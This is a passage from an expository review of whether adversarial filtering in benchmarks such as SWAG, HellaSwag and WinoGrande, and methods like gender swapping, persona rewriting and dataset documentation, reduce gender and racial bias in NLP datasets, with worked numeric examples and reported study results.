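When they repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the LSTM had written too few endings that could pass for human ones. SWAG was thus low in artifacts only as measured by the classifiers that had filtered it. If the reduction in social bias depends on this reduction in artifacts, it is no more reliable.

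### The claim about elicited bias and films

Zellers and colleagues claimed that limiting artifacts helps with some bias from data elicitation, but not with the bias in movies. They based this claim on earlier studies of other data: Rudinger and colleagues' work on SNLI, and the film studies by Schofield and Mehr and by Sap and colleagues.

Researchers often treat artifacts and social bias as related problems. Gururangan and colleagues mention SNLI's gender and racial stereotypes when discussing artifacts. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) uses "biases" and "artifacts" interchangeably. Readers can easily assume from this that removing artifacts also removes social bias.

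The strongest point in favor of the claim is that SWAG's workers, unlike SNLI's, did not have to invent anything. But this would be true even if SWAG were unfiltered, so the filter is not the reason. If a researcher filtered sentences that people had written on request, any stereotypes the filter missed would remain.

The filter itself may help when words for gender reveal the correct label. In SNLI, true hypotheses often leave out a person's gender and false ones often change it, as *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022) also notes. Making words such as "person" equally common under every label would remove the first clue.

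This benefit applies only to words that are more common under one label than under another. It also concerns how the dataset uses words for gender, not what it associates with women and men.

### How a stereotype can survive filtering

Filtering can remove an artifact and leave a stereotype in place, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 questions about women and 100 about men, each with one right and three wrong endings. The right ending contains "smiles" in 60 of the questions about women and 20 of the questions about men. Before filtering, the language model uses "smiles" in a tenth of the wrong endings for each group.

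| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Right endings with "smiles" | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Wrong endings with "smiles", before filtering | 30 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Share of "smiles" endings that are right, before | 67% | 40% |
| Wrong endings with "smiles", after filtering | 180 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Share of "smiles" endings that are right, after | 25% | 25% |

Before filtering, a classifier can do well by choosing endings that contain "smiles", especially in examples about women. The filter adds wrong endings with "smiles" until the word is as common in wrong endings as in right ones. A quarter of the "smiles" endings are then right for both women and men, so choosing them is no better than guessing.

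Filtering did not change the correct answers, in which women smile three times as often as men, but the association between women and smiling became stronger across all endings. Before filtering, "smiles" appeared in 22.5% of endings for women and 12.5% of those for men. Afterwards, it appeared in 60% and 20%.

In this example, the filter has still stopped the benchmark from rewarding the stereotype, because a model no longer gains by preferring "smiles" for a woman. But training a language model on the text of the questions would expose it to even more smiling women than before, and a count of word associations like the one on SNLI would easily reveal the stereotype.

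Even this partial benefit requires the classifier to identify which questions are about women, and in SWAG it often did not. Three of its four models used only the second sentence, and many film captions have "someone" as their subject, so the person's gender may be clear only from the first sentence. In that case the filter can match only the overall rate. In the example, 40% of all right endings contain "smiles", so the filter would raise the share of wrong endings containing it to 40% for both groups, or 120 of 300 in each. A "smiles" ending would then be right 33% of the time for women (60 of 180) and 14% for men (20 of 140). A stronger model that inferred gender from the first sentence would score higher by relying on the stereotype.

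The filter also favors endings that resemble real captions, which adds to any associations the LSTM had already learned from those captions. The ending about the sister with the doll shows that the LSTM could add gendered details of its own, but one example does not establish a pattern.

Zellers and colleagues were right that the bias of films would remain. This is almost unavoidable because the filtering loop replaces wrong endings but never changes the opening or the right answer. They also suggested that their method could be extended to build datasets free of gender or racial bias. To do this, the classifier would have to detect whether an ending reveals someone's gender or race, instead of whether a machine wrote it, and the loop would have to be able to discard right answers.

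### HellaSwag and the removal of films

HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, has about 25,000 questions from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and none from films. GPT, a stronger language model than SWAG's LSTM, generated the wrong endings, and BERT filtered them. On the finished dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

Leaving out films removes film bias from the questions more completely than filtering could. But the HellaSwag paper does not give this as the reason for leaving them out, and it does not measure whether how-to articles portray women or racial groups any better than films do. GPT, which wrote the wrong endings, had also learned from books, so those endings could still contain patterns from fiction.

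Models trained on HellaSwag still scored 69% on SWAG's film questions, although that training included no film captions. Models trained on SWAG scored only 28% on the WikiHow questions, about the same as guessing. Leaving films out of the training data to avoid film bias may therefore reduce accuracy on film questions less than one might expect, although some of the 69% probably comes from recognizing machine-written text.

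In HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues mention social bias only in a footnote, which cites past work showing that people who write endings introduce unwanted gender and racial biases. Later studies also found stereotypes in sentences and profiles written by language models, so replacing human writers with models does not solve the problem.

HellaSwag's artifacts are also a problem. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the opening text from its questions and found that, on average, 68% of models' answers stayed the same. All ten models in one comparison answered 18% of the questions correctly without the opening. Chizhov and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 10,042 validation questions, and it flagged implausible wording in the wrong options of 85.1% of them. One option, for example, contains the phrase "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or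 vinyl seats".

The 68% includes questions that a model got wrong both with and without the opening, so it does not mean that models can solve 68% of HellaSwag without the opening. The opening still helped. One model with 32 billion parameters answered 24% of the questions correctly only with the opening, and 2% only without it. But the filter failed to remove many of the clues that newer models can use.

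Gemini also marked 4.7% of the questions as ethically problematic, mostly for offensive language or violence, and in several cases for content about weapons, drugs or sex. Gemini did not check specifically for gender or racial stereotypes, so this result cannot show how many remained after filtering.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a large supply of alternative wrong answers. AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering") instead deletes whole examples from an existing dataset, so it could remove stereotyped right answers, which SWAG's filter could not.

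*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) developed its adversarial filtering method for a test of commonsense reasoning based on Winograd schemas. These are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. In WinoGrande, a blank replaces the pronoun, and the model chooses between two options to fill it.

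People wrote these sentences on request, so elicitation bias could enter as it did in SNLI. Mechanical Turk workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, each including a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article to encourage variety. Three other workers checked every question, which left about 53,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues set aside 6,000 of them to train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and used it to turn the other 47,000 into embeddings. AFLite then repeated these steps:

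1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, to predict the answer from the embedding.
2. Test each classifier on the questions it was not trained on.
3. Give each question a score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete up to 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 75%.

The process stopped once fewer than 500 questions qualified for deletion, leaving 12,282. Many of the deleted questions had a pattern of positive and negative words. In one, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, and the model has to identify which of them is weak. It can do so by matching the negative word to the negative description. This pattern is hard to detect by counting individual words, which gives AFLite an advantage over filters based on PMI.

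WinoGrande also required workers to write their social questions about two people of the same gender, so a model cannot pick the answer using the stereotype that doctors are men and nurses are women. This protection comes from the instructions, not from AFLite, and it works only within each question. Across questions, workers could still write mostly about cooking when both people were women and about football when both were men. The rule does not cover race, which names can suggest.

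Sakaguchi and colleagues tested for gender bias with Winogender, a set of 720 questions about pronouns and occupations. They compared a model's accuracy on questions where the pronoun matched the occupation's majority gender with its accuracy on questions where the pronoun did not. For female pronouns, the gap was 0.8 percentage points for RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande and 1.6 points for RoBERTa trained on DPR, an older dataset of similar questions. For male pronouns, the gaps were 0.8 and 0.9 points, respectively.

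This is very weak evidence that AFLite reduces gender bias. The percentages imply about 120 questions per group, so the two models' scores differ by one question on female pronouns and are identical on male ones. The comparison is between two datasets rather than one dataset before and after filtering. Sakaguchi and colleagues also put the 31,000 questions that AFLite had removed back into the training data.

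Filtering can also undo the balance within sentence pairs. In a complete pair, each option is right once, so a model that always prefers one name scores exactly 50%. AFLite often deletes one sentence of a pair and keeps the other. About a third of the filtered questions have no partner according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, or slightly more than half according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). If a model prefers names common among white Americans, a single remaining sentence may reward that preference, which a complete pair would cancel out.

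WinoGrande has proved a better test of reasoning than HellaSwag in one respect. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text, Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. They attribute this to the answer options, which are single words and offer few clues on their own. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* is more critical, noting that many of the filtered questions are not true Winograd schemas and that a system scored 91.2% despite little progress in commonsense reasoning.

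### What AFLite might do to SNLI's stereotypes

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to other datasets, including SNLI. The strictest version cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. The table compares RoBERTa's accuracy on the full set, the filtered set, and a random selection of the same size as the filtered set.

| | Full SNLI | Random selection | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
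| Premise and hypothesis | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| Hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |

The filter removed many artifacts, though 48.5% accuracy is still well above the roughly one third expected from guessing. The main experiments do not test whether the filter also removed stereotypes. This would be most useful to know for SNLI, where earlier researchers had measured them.

The best argument that limiting artifacts also limits elicited bias is that AFLite deletes typical, predictable examples and keeps less typical ones. When Le Bras and colleagues applied it to photos, the remaining pictures of monarch butterflies were more varied and included a cocoon. In SNLI, the association between women and gossip is strongest in sentences that might be true, so a classifier could use it as a clue to the label, and AFLite would tend to delete those pairs.

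But some of the most harmful pairs may be harder to predict. A worker labeled an insult about a woman's shorts "definitely true", although nothing in the caption supported it. A classifier that labels unsupported details neutral would get this pair wrong, and AFLite would then keep it. If AFLite kept such pairs while removing most others, they would make up a larger share of the data. This outcome is not certain, because AFLite removed most of the deliberately mislabeled points in artificial data. However, human accuracy fell from 88.1% on SNLI to 77.8% on the filtered set, which suggests that doubtful labels are more common there. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may also delete examples that are simply easy.

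*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied AFLite to several test sets with different models. Stronger models tended to remove more examples in the first round, and on two of the test sets they left fewer at the end. A dataset's gender balance after filtering could therefore also depend on which model does the filtering.

A fair test of whether filtering reduces bias would compare the filtered set with a random selection of the same size, as Le Bras and colleagues did for accuracy. Without that comparison, the filtered set could look less biased only because it is smaller. Suppose a stereotyped word occurs ten times with "women" in the full SNLI. If filtering removed pairs evenly, fewer than two of these occurrences would remain, below the minimum of five that Rudinger and colleagues used. The word would disappear from the list of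 significant associations even if the stereotype were as strong as before.

### Bias measured before and after filtering

No test of how adversarial filtering affects gender or racial bias has been found for SWAG, HellaSwag or SNLI, though one may exist. For WinoGrande, researchers can compare the questions AFLite kept with those it removed, because Sakaguchi and colleagues released both sets.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models*, looked for gender bias in the first sentences of SWAG questions, which the filter never changes. They took these sentences from 73,547 questions and kept those in which a single gendered pronoun referred to a word that did not show gender. This left 663 sentences, of which they judged 602 to be biased. One describes a belly dancer "shaking her hips and body".

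Ye and colleagues define bias too broadly to show that captions are stereotyped. They count a sentence as biased if its pronoun gives a gender to a neutral word, but whoever described the belly dancer could presumably see a woman. The 663 sentences are more useful for testing models. When Ye and colleagues hid the pronouns, BERT favored a male word in 542 sentences, though usually by a small margin.

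The closest thing to a direct test is *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), in which Zhou, Sap and colleagues studied 86,000 tweets that people had labeled as toxic or harmless. Models trained on such labels often flag harmless tweets in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, as toxic. Zhou and colleagues used AFLite to reduce the training data to a third, trained RoBERTa on what remained, and compared it with a model trained on a random third. They also tried keeping all the data and correcting some of the labels.

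| Measure | All data | Random third | AFLite third | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between African American English and the toxic label | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.358 | 0.345 |
| Harmless tweets in African American English that the model flagged | 16.8% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Tweets flagged, Black authors | 12.6% | 13.2% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Tweets flagged, white authors | 7.2% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 6.9% |

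AFLite weakened the link between dialect and toxicity in the data, but the model trained on that data flagged just as many harmless tweets in the dialect. The gap between Black and white authors narrowed from 5.4 to 4.3 percentage points, but the ratio barely changed. Black authors were flagged 1.59 times as often as white authors with AFLite and 1.60 times as often with a random third of the data.

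AFLite did no better with harmless mentions of minority groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The model trained on the AFLite-filtered data wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless tweets containing such words, compared with 10.2% for the model trained on all the data and 9.3% for the one trained on a random third. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show no improvement.

Another filter, which kept the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, reduced the rate of wrong flags on African American English to 13.7%. But the gap between Black and white authors was still 5.3 points, almost the same as with all the data.

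Correcting the labels worked better than any of the filters on both measures. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets labeled toxic into a variety of English associated with white speakers. If a classifier judged the new version harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless, which changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. They checked 50 of these changes by hand and agreed with 84%. They warn against using this procedure in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. For gender, *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) similarly reports that adding examples to balance the genders reduced occupational bias in BERT, but only slightly in two other models.

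Unlike the bias in SWAG, the bias that Zhou and colleagues studied in tweets comes largely from people's judgments of what is toxic. But AFLite and SWAG's filter both treat the given answers as correct. AFLite could not detect that a harmless tweet was mislabeled, and SWAG's filter could not detect that a film's next scene was a stereotype.

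## Other changes to dataset design: hiding names, swapping gender, balancing and documentation

Besides filtering out wrong answers, dataset makers can change the text by hiding who the characters are, swapping male and female words, or rewriting what characters do. They can also collect more examples about underrepresented groups and publish who wrote the data and how it is skewed. Some of these methods change how often women appear and others change what women do, but each of the main experiments measured only one of these effects.

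### Names replaced with "someone"

Rohrbach and colleagues replaced each character's name in the LSMDC film captions with "someone", or with "people" for several names at once. Their aim was to remove details specific to one film's plot, not to reduce bias. A system that describes clips cannot see that a character's name is Abby.

Replacing names with "someone" probably hides race more thoroughly than gender. Some names suggest an ethnic background that English pronouns don't reveal, but the pronouns left in the text often show gender. Zellers and colleagues print a SWAG question in which someone in a cafeteria "holds a combination tray and bowl in one hand". The second sentence starts with "With the other, he", and one of the endings is "struggles to serve himself food with chopsticks". Another ending mentions a photo of "the blonde someone", so hair color can also remain.

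Actions and settings can suggest gender even without a pronoun. Another question opens with "Someone stands waiting with the bridesmaids." Without a name to go on, many readers will picture a woman because of the setting, but the person could be the groom.

Systems trained on these captions still learn to assign gender. Rohrbach and colleagues compare three systems' captions for one clip with a human description, which says that someone in an elf costume tries to calm some children and doesn't mention the character's gender. One system wrote "Someone is a man, someone is a man", another wrote that someone "looks at him", and the third mentioned "a little man with a little smile". The systems may have been right about this character, and one clip is little evidence of how often they default to men.

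Hiding names also makes it harder to tell whether two sentences are about the same person. *Identity-Aware Multi-Sentence Video Description* (2020) therefore added annotations to LSMDC that link people across neighboring clips. A key part of its model uses gender information to work out who is who. *A Comprehensive Review of the Video-to-Text Problem* (2021) describes another version of some of these captions that replaces names with labels such as "MaleName" and "FemaleName". These labels are better than "someone" for studying bias because researchers can count men and women even in sentences without pronouns.

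### Neutral names in Visual Commonsense Reasoning

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) presents Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a benchmark with 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes. Mechanical Turk workers looked at a still image and wrote a question, the right answer and a reason for it, referring to people by tags such as "person1". Before giving this text to BERT, the researchers replaced the tags with gender-neutral names such as Casey and Riley. The reason was again technical, because BERT had been trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain names but not numbered tags.

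These names hide little, because other words in the questions and answers can still reveal gender. In one example, the question is why Riley is riding a motorcycle in a hospital gown, and the answer is that "she had to leave the hospital in a hurry". In another, a wrong answer identifies one person as another's daughter. The main VCR model also receives the image, so a neutral name does not hide anyone's appearance.

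The tags themselves may help more. Workers used them instead of phrases such as "the woman on the right", so they had less reason to mention gender, race or appearance to identify someone. The researchers did not measure whether workers mentioned these less often.

The researchers did take gender into account when choosing the wrong answers. Each right answer also serves as a wrong answer to three other questions. They sorted the answers into those with a female pronoun, those with a male pronoun and the rest, and took wrong answers from the same group as the right one. Otherwise, a model could often have answered a question about a woman correctly by rejecting every answer that contained "he".

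This left few clues to the correct answer in the wording. BERT scored 27.6% when given only the answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. But if a worker's answer contains a stereotype, the method keeps it and repeats it in three other questions. Limiting artifacts in VCR therefore removed none of the elicited bias, although it stops a model from gaining much by favoring stereotyped answers without reading the question.

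VCR's creators acknowledge the problem in its datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions about a dataset. They write that film data is "highly biased against women and minorities" and that VCR, which comes from films and elicitation, is no different. They advise against using models trained on VCR in the real world.

### Swapping words for men and women

Counterfactual data augmentation copies each sentence that contains a gendered word, swaps the word for its counterpart, and adds the copy to the dataset. A shortened SWAG item shows the result:

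- Original: A woman sits at the piano. She sets her fingers on the keys.
- Copy: A man sits at the piano. He sets his fingers on the keys.

Unlike adversarial filtering, this method can change the associations with women and men in the right answers. In the invented example used to explain filtering, the right ending contained "smiles" in 60 of 100 questions about women and 20 of 100 about men. After swapping, 80 of the 200 right endings for each gender contain "smiles", so the word is no longer associated with women.

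More generally, suppose that a dataset has $n_w$ examples about women and $n_m$ about men, and that a word occurs in a share $p_w$ of the first and $p_m$ of the second. After swapping, its share is the same for both:

$$\frac{n_w p_w + n_m p_m}{n_w + n_m}$$

The larger group has more influence on the result. If there were two men for every woman, as in film scripts, "smiles" would occur in 33% of the right endings for both genders, closer to the men's original 20% than to the women's 60%. The new dataset would have equal numbers of women and men, but both would behave mostly as men do in films.

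Swapping gendered words works only if a program finds and swaps every one correctly. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, warn that the method can produce ungrammatical sentences and depends on incomplete word lists. "Her" should become "his" in "her fingers" but "him" in "the audience applauds her". The lists they used omitted "hag" and "wench", which are common in their data. Lists of male and female pairs also leave out non-binary people.

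Swapping gender causes further problems in some datasets. In SNLI, a program has to swap the gendered words in both sentences, because changing "woman" to "man" in only one can turn a true hypothesis into a false one. In SWAG, a program has nothing to swap in a caption that refers to people only as "someone". A swapped caption also no longer matches its film, which matters if a model also learns from the video.

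### Why race is harder to swap

COCO's caption writers seldom mentioned race, so a program that swapped racial terms would leave nearly all the captions unchanged.

The few racial terms that do occur are also used unevenly. If a program changed "a Black man" to "a white man", it would create a phrase that describers seldom use. It could not make the reverse change in most captions of white men, because they usually just say "a man". The program would also have to choose among several groups, since "Asian", unlike "she", has no single counterpart, and recognize when "black" and "white" describe a shirt or a car.

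Swapping first names is another option, but LSMDC has already removed them, and names don't reliably indicate race. A program that changed people's ethnicity would also have to change details such as traditional dress, or it would produce captions that few describers would write.

### New characters for a fantasy game

Dinan and colleagues tested gender swapping together with other methods on LIGHT, a dataset from a text-based fantasy game. Crowd workers had written the characters' personas (short self-descriptions) and conversations. Of the gendered words in the conversations, 73% were male, the highest share in the six dialogue datasets they compared. The share was almost exactly 50% in ConvAI2, another dataset with personas, so crowd workers do not always write mostly about men. The researchers think LIGHT's medieval setting encouraged old gender roles.

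The researchers first had three people check every persona for offensive content. They removed the personas that at least one reviewer objected to, just over 2% of the total, along with the related conversations. But no reviewer objected to a daughter who spends most of her time on household chores, or to a farmer's wife who thinks her husband stays with her out of duty. Reviewing submissions for offensive content can therefore miss ordinary stereotypes, as SNLI's label checks did.

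The researchers then asked workers to write an opposite-gender version of each gendered persona, so that a king's description became a queen's. If the original mentioned the character's father, the new one mentioned a mother. Doing this by hand avoided the grammatical errors that automatic swapping introduces.

Because female characters could still be described in sexist ways, Dinan and colleagues also asked workers to create new personas. They gave examples, such as a woman who is passionate about exploring the world, and told the workers to avoid stereotypes. The workers nevertheless created three times as many male characters as female ones, compared with 1.6 times as many in the original data.

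This does not mean that the instructions failed completely. They asked for diverse characters without stereotypes, not for equal numbers of men and women. The new women may have been less stereotyped than the old ones, but the researchers did not measure this. They brought the numbers close to balance by discarding new male characters:

| | Original LIGHT | With the new personas |
|---|---|---|
| Female characters | 159 | 646 |
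| Male characters | 258 | 608 |
| Characters of no stated gender | 1,460 | 3,602 |
| References to women in personas | 439 | 2,215 |
| References to men in personas | 1,238 | 2,543 |

Other workers used these personas to write 507 new conversations, about 6% as much text as the original dataset. The researchers encouraged them to assume that men and women are equal in the fantasy world.

Dinan and colleagues compared a model trained on the original data with versions that used automatic swapping, the new conversations, control labels, or all three. A control label specifies whether a reply should contain male words, female words, both or neither. The model trained on the original data exaggerated that data's skew toward male words. In one reply, it gave the speaker's name as Abigail and her title as "the king of this kingdom". Even when the human reply contained only female gendered words,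 nearly 78% of the gendered words in the model's reply were male.

Each method improved the balance, and the combination worked best. The two versions with control labels came closest to the human replies' mix of male and female words, but the comparison favors them because their labels in the test were based on the human reply. A classifier flagged 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% of the original model's and 13.0% of the human replies. When the researchers set the combined model to avoid gendered words, human judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender but considered the conversations just as engaging.

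These results are good evidence that developers can control how often a model uses male and female words, but weaker evidence about stereotypes. For example, one queen in LIGHT spends her days doing embroidery, and a model that wrote more lines like hers would score better on gender balance.

### Rewriting what characters do

*POWERTRANSFORMER* (2020) takes the opposite approach, leaving the characters' gender alone and changing their verbs. It presents a system that rewrites a sentence to give a character more or less agency, using the verb labels of Sap and colleagues:

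1. The system removes the verbs that indicate high or low agency.
2. It receives the desired level of agency as a label.
3. It writes a new version of the sentence, with a higher probability for verbs at that level.

For example, the system can change "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" to "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". It learned from short stories and paraphrased television subtitles. When the task was to raise or lower the agency in a test sentence, it reached the target level 86% of the time. Human judges generally preferred its results to those of two older methods.

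The revisions can change what happens in a story. One changed "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class", and another had Clint walk down a trail instead of pausing on it. A screenwriter can reject such a change, but in a dataset of film captions it would make the description wrong. The answer marked correct in a SWAG question would then describe something that never happened in the film.

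The researchers also applied the system to the narration in 767 film scripts. They revised only the sentences about women, to give the women more agency, and used regression to compare the women with the men. A positive coefficient means a kind of verb is more typical of men, the reverse of Sap and colleagues' coding.

| Kind of verb | Original scripts | Revised scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High agency | 1.2 | −62.6 |
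| Low agency | −0.3 | 8.7 |

The revision reversed the gap instead of closing it. A coefficient as large as −62.6 usually means the measure separates the two groups almost perfectly. If so, a classifier could identify the women by their unusually forceful verbs, and the attempt to remove a stereotype would have created a new artifact. It would be better to revise women's sentences only until their average matched the men's.

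The measurement also favors the system, because it scores the revisions with the same list of verbs that guided them. The revisions did not add any women to the scripts, so women were still 32% of the characters whose gender the researchers could infer, and the average woman appeared in 27 passages of narration, compared with 34 for the average man.

### Why equal numbers are not enough

A model can treat men and women differently even if its training data contains equal numbers of each. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) found that image-recognition models can amplify gender differences even after researchers balance the data.

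Balancing a dataset on one property can leave it unbalanced on others. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photos of men and women cooking, but children appear more often in the women's photos. A model could still connect cooking with women through the children, whom nobody counted. The ManyNames photos have a similar problem on a larger scale, since they are nearly balanced by gender overall, but the people in the sports photos are mostly male.

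Balancing several groups at once can also leave little data. Only 226 of the COCO photos that Zhao and colleagues labeled mainly show a darker-skinned woman. If researchers deleted photos until there were equal numbers of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, at most 904 photos would remain. Collecting new photos would avoid this loss but cost more.

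### What benchmark papers report about people

Documenting a dataset can make users aware of a skew and help researchers find the cause, although it does not change the data. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined how often dataset makers provide documentation. The researchers read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension, and analyzed the data of 20. The benchmarks include HellaSwag and WinoGrande but not SNLI or SWAG.

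Human annotators worked on 29 of the benchmarks. For 17 of these, the papers gave no demographic information about the annotators, and none of the papers gave the annotators' gender, age or ethnicity. Half of the 30 papers gave no criteria for choosing annotators. About two thirds of the papers used the words "diverse" or "diversity", but always to describe the variety of topics, questions or vocabulary rather than of people.

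Only one paper reported measures to improve social representation, and none gave better representation as a reason for creating its benchmark. Three papers mentioned social bias in their data. One of them, the paper on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, noted that the question writers tended to use masculine pronouns for scientists.

Kraft and colleagues used software to match the people and places in the benchmark questions to entries in Wikidata. Men clearly outnumbered women in all the benchmarks based on Wikipedia. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data. Most places were in North America and Western Europe. The United States accounted for 56% of the location names in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 31% in StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

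Among the commonsense benchmarks, WinoGrande and HellaSwag had the most even numbers of men and women. CommonsenseQA was far less balanced. The software found only 28 male and 5 female entries in it, so Kraft and colleagues also searched for gendered words. They found "he", "man" or "his" in 179 questions, but "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in only 49. Women's share of these questions is about a fifth, lower than their share of characters in film scripts, so a dataset that people write on request can have a worse representation skew than film. Gender made no difference to the answers, so the questions could have featured women just as easily.

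The word search is more convincing than some of the results from Wikidata. In WinoGrande and in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Kraft and colleagues found several athletic professions among the men's most common occupations and more entertainment jobs among the women's. But the people in these questions are mostly invented characters with ordinary names. The software probably matched many of them to famous people with the same name, whose jobs and religions are irrelevant to the questions. It also did not count people described only as "a man" or "she", which makes the even balance in HellaSwag less certain. The study includes no results for race.

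Kraft and colleagues suggest that these skews may come partly from a lack of diversity among the people who create benchmarks. They could not test this statistically, because most of the papers do not describe those people.
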